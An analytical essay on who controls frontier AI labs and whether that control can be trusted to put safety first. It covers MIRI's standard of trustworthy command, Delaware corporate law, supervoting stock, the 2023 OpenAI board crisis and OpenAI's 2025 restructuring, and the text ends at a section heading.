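# Who commands the frontier AI labs, and whether that command can be trusted to put safety first

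## What trustworthy command means and how to test for it

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train AI models at or near the most capable level. At each of these five companies, a small group of people decides what to train next, which tests a model must pass and when customers get it. Their power comes partly from documents such as charters and contracts, and partly from things no document records, such as whether the staff would follow them to a new company. Whether they would hold back a dangerous model under financial, competitive or government pressure depends mostly on governance, which differs greatly among the five.

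A demanding version of that question came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the danger from AI more capable than people. In November 2017 he wrote an informal reply to a researcher who wanted to know what a good project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at any mental task) would look like. After repeatedly failing to produce a revision they were happy with, MIRI staff published the original with light edits in May 2022. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022), as the published reply is titled, asks for trustworthy command, the ability to keep dangerous research inside the project, security against spies, a commitment to the common good, a deep grasp of how hard alignment is (getting an AI system to pursue what its makers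 intend), and enough resources to stay a year or more ahead of less careful rivals. In a comment under the 2022 post, Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote that no existing project came anywhere near adequacy on all six.

### The four levels of command

For Yudkowsky, command means control of a project's intellectual property, including a running AGI. Both legal and practical control have to be trustworthy. Legal control is the power that charters, shares, contracts and statutes give a person or body. Practical control is the power to get one's way regardless of those documents.

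Yudkowsky grades projects on four levels. The lowest, "token", requires only that nobody with either kind of power opposes the idea of aligning AGI, wants "an AGI in every household", or rejects what he considers the easy parts of the strategy. His first example of someone who fails is Larry Page, the co-founder of Google. By his account, Page starts from a decent moral view, that mistreating a sentient being is wrong even if it runs on silicon. But Page rejects the ideas that a very capable system could have any possible goal, that systems with quite different goals would tend towards the same dangerous strategies, and that human values are complicated and easy to get wrong. So Page expects AGI to turn out friendly unaided, and is liable to see alignment work as an attempt to keep it "chained up". This is a critic's summary and doesn't quote Page.

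The other example is Elon Musk, who in December 2015 apparently wanted to publish the code of superhuman AI for anyone to use. Musk held one seat on OpenAI's board at the time of writing. For Yudkowsky that settled nothing: if Musk could in practice sway a majority of the directors, OpenAI missed even the token level. (Musk left the board in February 2018.)

A project reaches "improving" when a legal contract transfers control of the intellectual property from the board to a walled-off research team that understands alignment. To reach the much higher standard of "adequate", everyone in the command structure, including every member of the board with the final say, must be fully aware that alignment is difficult and dangerous. The board must also accept that the technical leaders keep the means to erase the disks, in case the directors suddenly decide to release the AI to the world. MIRI explains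 in the forum post *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* that non-technical leaders cannot interfere, and will not object, if the technical leaders need to delete the code or abort the project.

At the "excellent" level, no government or other local authority could step in and undo the safety measures. Yudkowsky imagines Iceland understanding the danger and protecting a project, but he adds that trying to arrange this would probably make things worse, so this level is of little use as a target.

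The higher levels of this ladder offer less evidence that an outsider could check. Lawyers can read a contract that moves control to a research team, but "Adequate" depends on what directors believe and would tolerate in a crisis, and directors have good reason to profess concern whether or not they feel it. An engineer who wiped the disks against the board's orders would also be destroying company property, which is presumably why the board has to accept the idea in advance.

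### What the demand assumes

The disk-erasure clause makes more sense given the scenario Yudkowsky expects. For at least a year, a project will have AGI that it cannot yet align well enough to use, even for the limited task of stopping others from destroying the world. During that year, anyone with the code could remove the safeguards, run the system at full power and cause the catastrophe at once, so a single decision could be irreversible. Boards can panic or be captured by a forceful person, so their good judgment in ordinary times is little assurance that they would decide well in that year. He also expects whoever commands the first AGI to hold a veto over every later use of such systems, which would make a bad commander very hard to remove.

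If a project with adequate secrecy merges with a laxer one, Yudkowsky gives the combined project the laxer grade, and he applies the same rule to the other dimensions. By that logic, a careful lab with a careless owner gets the owner's grade, not an average of the two.

Critics could complain that this standard measures agreement with MIRI. To be "fully aware" of the difficulty of alignment, a director must accept that it is as difficult as MIRI thinks. A board that put the chance of catastrophe at one in fifty might halt a release without hesitation and still fail the standard. Yudkowsky's remarks on the related matter of alignment mindset give this complaint some support. He wrote that getting that mindset into a new project "essentially has to go through trusting me or Nate Soares", a MIRI colleague, though he made a partial exception for the researcher Paul Christiano. Even sympathetic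 outsiders did not share that confidence. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) records a recommended grant of $3.75 million over three years, but also that the funder had limited its 2016 grant to $500,000 because MIRI's approach to research had not convinced it. Bensinger says that by 2022 Yudkowsky and Soares themselves felt that their past alignment research had failed.

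A reader commenting as CronoDAS also raised the practical objection that secrecy leads to groupthink, and that each extra person who knows the plan might notice a stupid mistake. A board whose members all have the same view of the danger could be prone to groupthink too.

The complaint seems right about the adequate level as written, but it weakens the rest less. Even a reader who thinks MIRI is far too pessimistic has reason to care who can block a release, as long as they accept that some future model might be too dangerous to release and that the pressure to release it could be strong. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a related safeguard, board-approved red lines on how much authority AI systems may have in speeding up AI research. That proposal relies on the board to keep the project from moving too fast, whereas Yudkowsky wanted the technical leaders to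 act as a check on the board. Whether the board or the technical leaders would be the better safeguard depends on who they are.

### Boards, duties and public benefit corporations

Most of the relevant company law is that of Delaware, where large American companies are usually incorporated. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board of directors manages the company or directs those who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Shareholders normally elect the directors, and the directors hire and dismiss the chief executive, so someone who claims to control a lab is usually claiming the power to choose its board. The exception for charters matters because it allows arrangements that an ordinary company would never adopt.

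*Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) explains that directors of an ordinary company have a duty to try to maximise its long-term value for stockholders, and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. A director could still vote to delay a model on the ground that a disaster would ruin the company, but permanently sacrificing profit for humanity's sake would be much harder to defend.

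A public benefit corporation loosens this. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Delaware's Court of Chancery clarified part of that duty in July 2026, in a case about MPower Financing, a lender short of cash. Its directors had accepted a rescue that would raise two creditors' combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, relying on the rule that directors who sell control must seek the best price. The court held that directors of a public benefit corporation do not have to pursue price alone. It then dismissed the suit because an independent and informed committee had made the decision. The plaintiffs had not challenged how the committee weighed the other interests, so the court did not have to decide what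 would count as a bad balance.

The public benefit corporation form lets directors put safety first but hardly compels them to. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help. An informed, disinterested decision stands unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it, and owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director conflicted. Only shareholders can sue to enforce directors' duty to balance competing interests, and they need 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less, as it is for any company worth over $100 million. So a board that releases a risky model after a proper discussion is about as safe from a lawsuit as a board that holds the model back.

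Nonprofit control goes further, at least on paper. A nonprofit has no shareholders, its directors commonly choose their own successors, and it pursues a mission instead of profit. It can control a commercial company by holding the voting shares or the right to appoint the directors. Fortune (2024) quoted a rule from OpenAI's earlier structure that the board determines when the company has reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not extend to such a system. A handful of directors could in principle have denied the company's main commercial partner access to its most valuable product.

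### How a small stake becomes a majority

Founders can also keep control through supervoting stock, shares that carry more votes than their share of the company's value. Suppose a founder owns a fraction *f* of all the shares, each with *k* votes, and everyone else's shares carry one vote. For every share in the company the founder casts *kf* votes and the others cast 1 − *f*, so the founder's part of the total is

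*kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*).

If a founder holds 10% of the shares with ten votes on each, and every other share has one vote, the founder has 1 / (1 + 0.9), or 52.6%, of the votes. A founder with a fraction *f* of the shares and *k* votes on each has a majority when *kf* exceeds 1 − *f*, or equivalently when *f* exceeds 1 / (*k* + 1).

| Votes per founder share | Stake above which the founder has a majority | Founder's votes with a 10% stake |
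|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 52.6% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 69.0% |
| 70 | 1.4% | 88.6% |

*The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2019) illustrates the ten-vote row with a company of 1,000 shares, where a founder with 91 shares has 910 votes and the public has 909. The formula overstates the founder's power if other early investors also hold shares with extra votes. At the games company Zynga, the founder's shares carried seventy votes each, but other early holders had seven votes per share, and the founder's 10% stake carried 63.5% of the votes.

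A charter can also directly fix a group's share of the votes or board seats. The Ford family has 40% of the votes at Ford regardless of its stake, which was 1.78% of the equity in early 2015. The family behind the New York Times elects 70% of the company's board with less than 11% of the equity. Anthropic has borrowed the first arrangement for its founders' votes and the second for the trust that chooses most of its directors.

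Bebchuk and Kastiel think controllers who own only a sliver of a company's equity are dangerous for investors. An ordinary chief executive can lose the job, and a majority owner bears most of the cost of a mistake, but these controllers face neither check. The same insulation could help or hurt safety, because a founder whom nobody can remove can refuse a profitable launch and can just as easily ignore everyone who asks for a delay.

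Stock exchange rules add to the insulation. When one person or group holds more than 50% of the voting power, the firm may count as a "controlled company". According to Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook*, Nasdaq does not require such a company to have a majority of independent directors or an independent committee to set executives' pay. Guests on the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance said the United States has more than 900 controlled public companies, and named Meta and Alphabet among the prominent ones with two classes of stock.

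### Control without a majority

The law has long recognised that people can control a company without owning most of its votes. The Delaware judge J. Travis Laster traces the idea back more than a century in *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). In 1938 a Delaware court found that a chief executive with 11% of the stock controlled the company. Since 1948, American securities regulators have defined control as the power to direct management and policies, "whether through the ownership of voting securities, by contract, or otherwise".

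Delaware's legislature narrowed the state's test for who counts as a controlling stockholder in 2025. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (2025), a controlling stockholder must now have a majority of the votes for directors, equivalent power by contract or otherwise, or at least a third of the votes and enough managerial authority to have equivalent power. The chief executive of 1938 had well under a third of the votes.

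These definitions exist to regulate investors and owners. At an AI lab, practical control can instead lie with researchers who could resign together, a supplier of computing power, or the few people who understand a model well enough to judge whether it is safe.

### Five questions for each company

MIRI's demand becomes usable once it is broken into questions that public evidence can at least partly answer.

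1. Who has legal control? Charters, share classes and appointment rights usually settle this.
2. Who has practical control? The best evidence is a dispute in which the people with formal power wanted one thing and someone else wanted another.
3. Who can veto a release? A safety veto is the power to delay, stop or withdraw a model against the wishes of management. A committee that only advises does not have one.
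4. Do these people treat alignment as difficult and dangerous? Delays, spending and refused contracts count for more here than speeches, and a director need not share MIRI's odds to pass.
5. Has anyone tested the arrangement, and who won? A veto that nobody has used against a valuable product may work, or may collapse on first contact with investors and staff.

Readers who reject MIRI's pessimism will most often disagree with the answers to the fourth question. The other four questions make sense on almost any view of the risk. The resulting ratings are an editorial judgment based on the public record, and MIRI has not endorsed them.

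## The removal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023

The best-known clash between legal and practical control at a frontier lab took place at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that governed the company dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. By the following Tuesday, the directors had agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board. Much of what outsiders know about those days emerged later, from a podcast interview, a law firm's review and sworn evidence in a lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit. Elon Musk brought the lawsuit and, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, lost it in 2026.

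### A board with full legal power

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" subsidiary to raise money. Investors' returns had a ceiling, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. Microsoft owned a minority stake, and employees and other investors held theirs through a separate holding company. None of these owners could appoint or remove the nonprofit's directors.

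In its announcement of the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) called the nonprofit "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" and said the board's fundamental responsibility was to advance the mission. Most directors were independent and held no equity. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert witness, told the jury that a nonprofit's board may discharge a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. OpenAI's bylaws also let a majority of directors remove any colleague by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

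OpenAI's board had six directors in November 2023. Four of them voted to remove Altman: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who chaired the board.

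They needed all four of those votes. Earlier in the year the board had nine members, so a majority was five. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd then left for separate reasons, which reduced the majority to four. In an October 2025 deposition for the Musk case, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it had not been feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

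### From Friday to Tuesday

The directors told Altman on a video call that he was being removed, minutes before they told the public. At the trial Altman recalled answering, "If this is the decision, this is a terrible way to execute it", and hearing that it was too late to stop, according to live coverage by Lopatto (2026). In their statement the directors said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this had hindered their work. They gave no example. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and said they expected a "seamless transition".

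The board had also removed Brockman as chairman while announcing that he would stay at the company. He quit that afternoon, as TheWrap reported the same day in *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*. Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, and two other researchers also resigned.

On Saturday investors, reportedly including Microsoft and the venture firm Thrive Capital, began to press for Altman's return. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of OpenAI shares that valued the company at roughly $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. The directors discussed reinstating Altman and reportedly agreed in principle to resign, but a deadline passed without a deal.

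That weekend the directors also explored a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Reuters reported that Sutskever confirmed these talks at the trial. In his deposition he said he did not know which side had approached the other first. He remembered a call with Anthropic's Dario and Daniela Amodei, and said he was very unhappy with the idea while the other directors were "a lot more supportive". Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

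Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Murati, whom the board had chosen to replace Altman two days earlier, wanted to rehire both men. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and dozens of employees announced they were leaving.

By Monday Microsoft had announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, as Good Morning America later recounted. The same day, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees, about 97%, signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board did. Sutskever signed it too and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. Nadella, meanwhile, said that "surprises are bad" and called for changes to how OpenAI was run, as Jones (2023) reports in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI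 governance changes*.

The two sides settled on Tuesday 21 November, and Altman returned as chief executive. It was OpenAI's third change of leader since Friday. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chair of a new board with the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors who had removed Altman to keep a seat. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and Altman agreed to an investigation. The share sale later went ahead.

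The old board formally picked its successors. Taylor and Summers later wrote that the former directors, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. But investors had reportedly put Taylor on a list of possible directors days earlier. Jurors in the Musk case also saw texts in which Nadella and Altman discussed new board members, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

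### What the directors held against Altman

Toner gave her reasons in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. By her account, directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and Altman had not told them that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, although he presented himself as a director without a financial interest. After Toner published a paper that displeased him, she said, he lied to other directors to get her off the board. She also said that he gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes on several occasions, as BNN Bloomberg (2024) also reported, which made it basically impossible to know how well those processes worked.

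Some of these examples are stronger than others. Taylor and Summers replied that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model already available for more than eight months, which would make the silence seem less suspicious. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) report that Toner said at the trial that the news had not surprised her, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. But Zilis testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis is hardly a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. OpenAI said that it had used Altman's name for the startup fund to get started quickly and that he had no personal investment in it. He gave up ownership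 of the fund in 2024.

The allegation about safety processes matters most to anyone who wants a board to be able to stop a release. OpenAI had an internal safety board that reviewed models before launch. Murati testified that Altman once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip that review. Futurism reported that she answered "no" when asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth.

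Sutskever described what seems to be the same episode, concerning the model GPT-4 Turbo, in a 52-page memo to the three independent directors before the vote. He accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other, and he thought dismissal was the right response. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he expected him to "find a way to make [the board's discussions] disappear".

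Questioning by OpenAI's lawyer showed that Sutskever had checked little of the memo. Murati had supplied most or all of its screenshots. She had also passed on another executive's claim that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had not spoken to that executive, or to Jason Kwon, whose view of the GPT-4 Turbo review Altman had supposedly misreported. He admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. The memo listed other people the directors might interview, but he knew of no attempt to interview them.

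So the public case on safety reviews depends heavily on Murati. Her account of what Altman told her is firsthand and deserves considerable weight, but the memo adds little independent support. Sutskever said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also said he had learned no new facts that changed his view, and at the trial he called Altman's conduct "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. By then he estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, which gave him a financial reason not to damage the company, but he also ran a competing start-up.

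The former directors' evidence in 2026 was broadly consistent with what Toner had said two years earlier. Toner described "a pattern of behavior, so no one single cause" (Fortune, 2026). McCauley described "buckets of concerns" that covered resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior staff. She also said the board had heard of a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty.

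Murati supplied much of the evidence against Altman. She told the court that he would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and that he created chaos. But she had wanted him to remain chief executive, and she had pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board", called himself honest and trustworthy, and attributed part of the conflict to "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Taylor and Summers wrote in his support in 2024 that they had found him "highly forthcoming" through six months of almost daily contact. Their account is useful evidence of how he treated the new board, but weaker evidence of how he treated the old one, since any chief executive who had just survived a dismissal for lack of candour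 would have reason to be careful.

### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a committee of the new board, chaired by Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 the company released a summary but not the report itself (OODA Loop, 2024).

According to that summary, which OpenAI published alongside its decision to keep Altman, WilmerHale found that the directors had dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about product safety, the pace of development, finances or statements to investors and customers. They had acted quickly and did not warn important partners, investigate fully or let Altman answer the complaints. They expected their decision to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale concluded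 that they had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

Good Morning America reported the last phrase as a finding that the removal "wasn't warranted". That is a considerably stronger claim, because a board with broad discretion can reasonably dismiss someone it is not forced to dismiss.

The finding about safety counts against the popular theory that the directors had seen some frightening technical breakthrough. Press reports at the time described a project called Q*, which dealt with mathematical reasoning. But the finding does not contradict Toner, who said that false reports about safety processes had contributed to a loss of trust. WilmerHale also judged the board's original statement accurate, including the complaint that Altman's lack of candour kept directors from doing their job. A board that no longer believes what the chief executive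 reports can be unable to oversee safety, even if it has no objection to any particular product. Schizer said in court that if Altman had released a model without a safety review and falsely told others that none was required, the board should not tolerate it, even if the model turned out to be safe.

Outsiders cannot compare WilmerHale's conclusions with the evidence behind them. Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the settlement that restored Altman, which made it awkward for them to judge whether he should have been removed. Neither fact shows that they judged badly. Sutskever, who was by then on bad terms with Altman, said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, though he could not assess the investigation.

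When the review ended, Altman rejoined the board, along with three new directors who had run large organisations or sat on other boards. OpenAI also created a whistleblower hotline and tightened its conflict-of-interest policy. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at the company, testified that she had worried the people who replaced the departing directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

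### Why legal power was not enough

The directors still had their legal authority after that weekend. Even after Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were three of the four remaining directors. They could have refused to resign and kept Shear in charge, and no shareholder could have voted them out, but they would have been governing a company with hardly any staff.

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat believable. Someone who resigned from OpenAI alone would have risked a salary and shares they could soon have sold. With the offer, almost the whole staff could move together to a company with plenty of money and computing power. Each new signature also made signing safer for the next person, and the letter committed nobody to leave on a particular day. Taylor later cited the support of "over 95% of employees" in Altman's defence. That figure is accurate, but it is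 better evidence of how badly people wanted the crisis to end with OpenAI intact than of Altman's honesty.

Campbell told the jury that she herself signed because she feared that OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought even less likely to devote itself to safety. She believed that "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate" was for Altman to return, according to a report that SarkariForms carried. At least one person therefore helped to defeat the board out of concern for safety, but how many others reasoned this way is unknown.

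The directors had little power over Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied much of the computing power it needed to train competitive models. "If there is no funding, there is no big computer," Sutskever told the court. Nadella testified that he had no warning of the dismissal, that he thought a director should have called him, and that he could not get clear reasons from the board afterwards. He called the affair "amateur city". He wanted to hire Altman and Brockman partly to stop them from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

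In the reported testimony, Nadella describes an offer of jobs but no threat to cut off OpenAI's computing. He probably did not need to threaten that. The American Bazaar reports that Microsoft was ready to absorb OpenAI's top executives and much of its other talent. Microsoft also had rights in OpenAI's technology. In an interview, Nadella had described Microsoft as "below them, above them and around them". He explained in court that he meant the technology, and that Microsoft would still have had a position in AI if OpenAI had imploded. The board's power to deny Microsoft a licence to AGI did not help the board either, because nobody had declared that OpenAI had built AGI.

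One exchange that week concerned the purpose of nonprofit control. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in substance, that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but he definitely disagreed at that moment.

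Toner's answer was defensible as a statement about nonprofits, because directors whose duty is to benefit humanity need not always preserve a commercial subsidiary. But destroying OpenAI would have made the world safer only if its work had stopped, and Microsoft was ready to continue that work under a board with no comparable mission. Yudkowsky's idea that technical leaders should be able to erase the disks has the same weakness. Deleting the code achieves much less when a partner has rights to the technology and the people who wrote it can start again elsewhere.

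### A faulty structure or a badly handled dismissal

Some conclude that nonprofit control could never have worked at a company so dependent on outside money. Others blame the directors, who acted without warning, gave little explanation and had not lined up support.

There is a strong case for blaming the directors. They had a long memo and had discussed Altman for weeks, yet they published a single vague sentence about candour. Toner later needed only a few minutes on a podcast to give concrete examples. The directors chose Murati to run the company without securing her support for the removal, and then chose Shear, who said he would investigate it. They approached Anthropic only after the dismissal. Sutskever said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, and that the process was "rushed" because the board was "inexperienced". A slower board could have put the allegations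 to Altman in writing, questioned the executives named in the memo, and briefed Nadella an hour before the announcement.

But the directors had a reason for secrecy. If Sutskever was right that Altman would have made the discussions disappear, each person they consulted made it more likely that they would never get to vote. They could also have lost their majority. Toner says that Altman was already trying to push her out in late October, and Sutskever admits that he supported her removal at least at one point. If a friend of Altman's had taken her seat, the board would have been split three to three. The directors may well have believed that unless they acted quickly, even if clumsily, they would not be able to act at all.

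A fuller explanation would not have removed the employees' financial interest in the share sale, or Microsoft's interest in keeping Altman close. Altman has kept his job even though many of the reasons for his removal have since become public, some of them under oath, but this is limited evidence that explaining them at the time would have made no difference. By the time Toner spoke, a new board had endorsed Altman, and employees no longer had to choose between two sets of leaders in the middle of a crisis.

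The directors may also simply have been wrong. If the memo mostly recorded ordinary quarrels between executives, the staff revolt may have corrected a bad decision. In that case, neither the structure nor the public relations was the main problem, and a governance system that let four people remove a competent chief executive on secondhand evidence deserved to fail. The unpublished WilmerHale record would help settle this more than any other document. Clear proof that Altman had lied about safety reviews would suggest that the directors wasted a case that could have divided the staff. If the record mostly describes personality clashes, more openness probably would not have saved them.

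The timing of the signatures would also help. If most employees signed only after Microsoft's offer, that would point to the structure as the cause, because an outside company would have supplied the means to defeat the board. If most signed before it, and told colleagues they were angry that the board had given no reasons, the directors' silence would look more damaging. Interviews about motives would have to separate loyalty to Altman from the share sale, pressure from colleagues and fears like Campbell's. Microsoft's internal messages from Friday and Saturday could show whether Nadella ever considered supporting Murati, or decided to get Altman back before hearing the board's reasons.

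On the available evidence, the board's poor handling of the dismissal explains the speed of its defeat better than OpenAI's structure does. It is very unlikely that 97% of the staff would have signed against a board that had published solid examples and had Murati's support. But OpenAI would still have depended on Microsoft, and a better-prepared board might have won the first week and then faced the same pressure at the next funding round. Another lab's board could provide a cleaner test if it dismissed a popular chief executive with its reasons published, its successor committed and its main investor informed. If that board also had to reverse itself within days, poor handling would no longer be a sufficient explanation.

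Delaying one model would be less disruptive than removing Altman. Employees would keep their leader and most likely their share sale, and Microsoft would have no departing executives to hire. The directors' failure to keep Altman out therefore does not show that they would have lost a dispute about a release. But they could have contested a release only if someone had told them about it in time, and they had voted to remove Altman because they no longer trusted him to tell them.

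## OpenAI's nonprofit control after the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI dissolved its most ambitious safety project, the Superalignment team, in May 2024, two months after Altman rejoined the board. The team studied how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, who had led it since July 2023, both resigned the month it was dissolved. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, but people who knew the team's work told reporters that it never received anything close to that share.

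Later that month the board created a Safety and Security Committee, with Altman among its first members, so the chief executive was helping to oversee himself. After a 90-day review, the committee recommended a more independent version of itself. Peters reported for The Verge in September 2024 that the new committee had authority to delay launches over safety concerns. Altman was no longer a member, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The Decoder lists the other members as D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

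### The plan to end nonprofit control

That same autumn, OpenAI was planning to remove its business from the nonprofit's control. The Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett explained in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the old structure made it hard to raise capital and pay employees in shares. The first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the commercial work altogether, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

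Two state officials could object. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in that state. Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan and said the nonprofit would stay in control.

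Jennings credits the change to "engagement and prompting" from herself and Bonta. This is the officials' own account, but it is easy to believe because either could have gone to court. They also had an advantage over OpenAI's directors in 2023, because they did not need the company's employees to stay.

### Who chooses the directors

OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation held 26% of the shares at closing, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The restructuring removed the ceiling on investors' returns and the nonprofit's claim to everything above it. In exchange, the foundation got ordinary shares and a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more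 than tenfold over 15 years.

The foundation's power comes from its Class N stock, which carries the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, regardless of the size of the foundation's stake. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell most of its assets or, except in some acquisitions, create other shares that vote on directors. Both states' texts give the foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them, so someone else may also be able to remove a director, though the foundation would still choose the replacement.

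The latest official figure for the foundation's stake is 26%, from October 2025, though later fundraising may have diluted it. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) describes a tax filing that valued the foundation's shares at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who regard the restructuring as a loss for the public, valued the stake at close to $200 billion. That would be about 23% of the $852 billion valuation KTVU gave for the whole company in May, though both figures are rounded and the company's valuation may have changed since.

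Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the foundation could sell every ordinary share and still choose the board. She sees this as a risk that investors should hear about before OpenAI lists its shares. For anyone who mainly cares about safety, it is one of the better features of the deal. The weak point is that the foundation's board can choose to give up the Class N stock. It must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a serious cut in its own rights, which gives the attorney general time to sue but not a veto.

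A stock market listing would expose this arrangement to many more investors. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026 (AP, 2026). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the listing would come in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). A month later Altman ruled out 2026 and gave the work needed on safety and alignment as a reason (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He may well have meant it, but Dina also reports that OpenAI's losses were widening and that Anthropic had overtaken it on revenue, either of which would be an ordinary business reason to wait.

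### A duty to consider only the mission

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance profit against other interests. On paper, OpenAI Group's charter sets a much stricter rule for safety and security issues. On these issues, directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders".

The rule has two gaps. First, Bracy notes that the company's articles do not define "safety and security". A director could classify the timing of a launch as a commercial matter and go back to balancing stockholders' interests against the mission. Second, a director could use the mission itself to argue that OpenAI must release a model quickly, because otherwise a less careful company will get ahead and shape AGI. The director may sincerely believe this, and the rule permits the argument because it does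 not rely on stockholders' interests. People at frontier labs who want to move fast usually offer reasons like this, which are nobler than profit.

OpenAI's charter, which the company agreed to keep following, partly answers the racing argument. If a careful project with good values comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, the charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that it still holds to this commitment and to explain what it has done to prepare.

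Enforcement would fall to very few people. Ordinary shareholders would be unlikely to sue a board for putting their profits first. The foundation could replace the directors, and California could sue in San Francisco over a breach of the memorandum. Bracy says the attorney general's office has confirmed that it is still investigating OpenAI.

### How a release decision works

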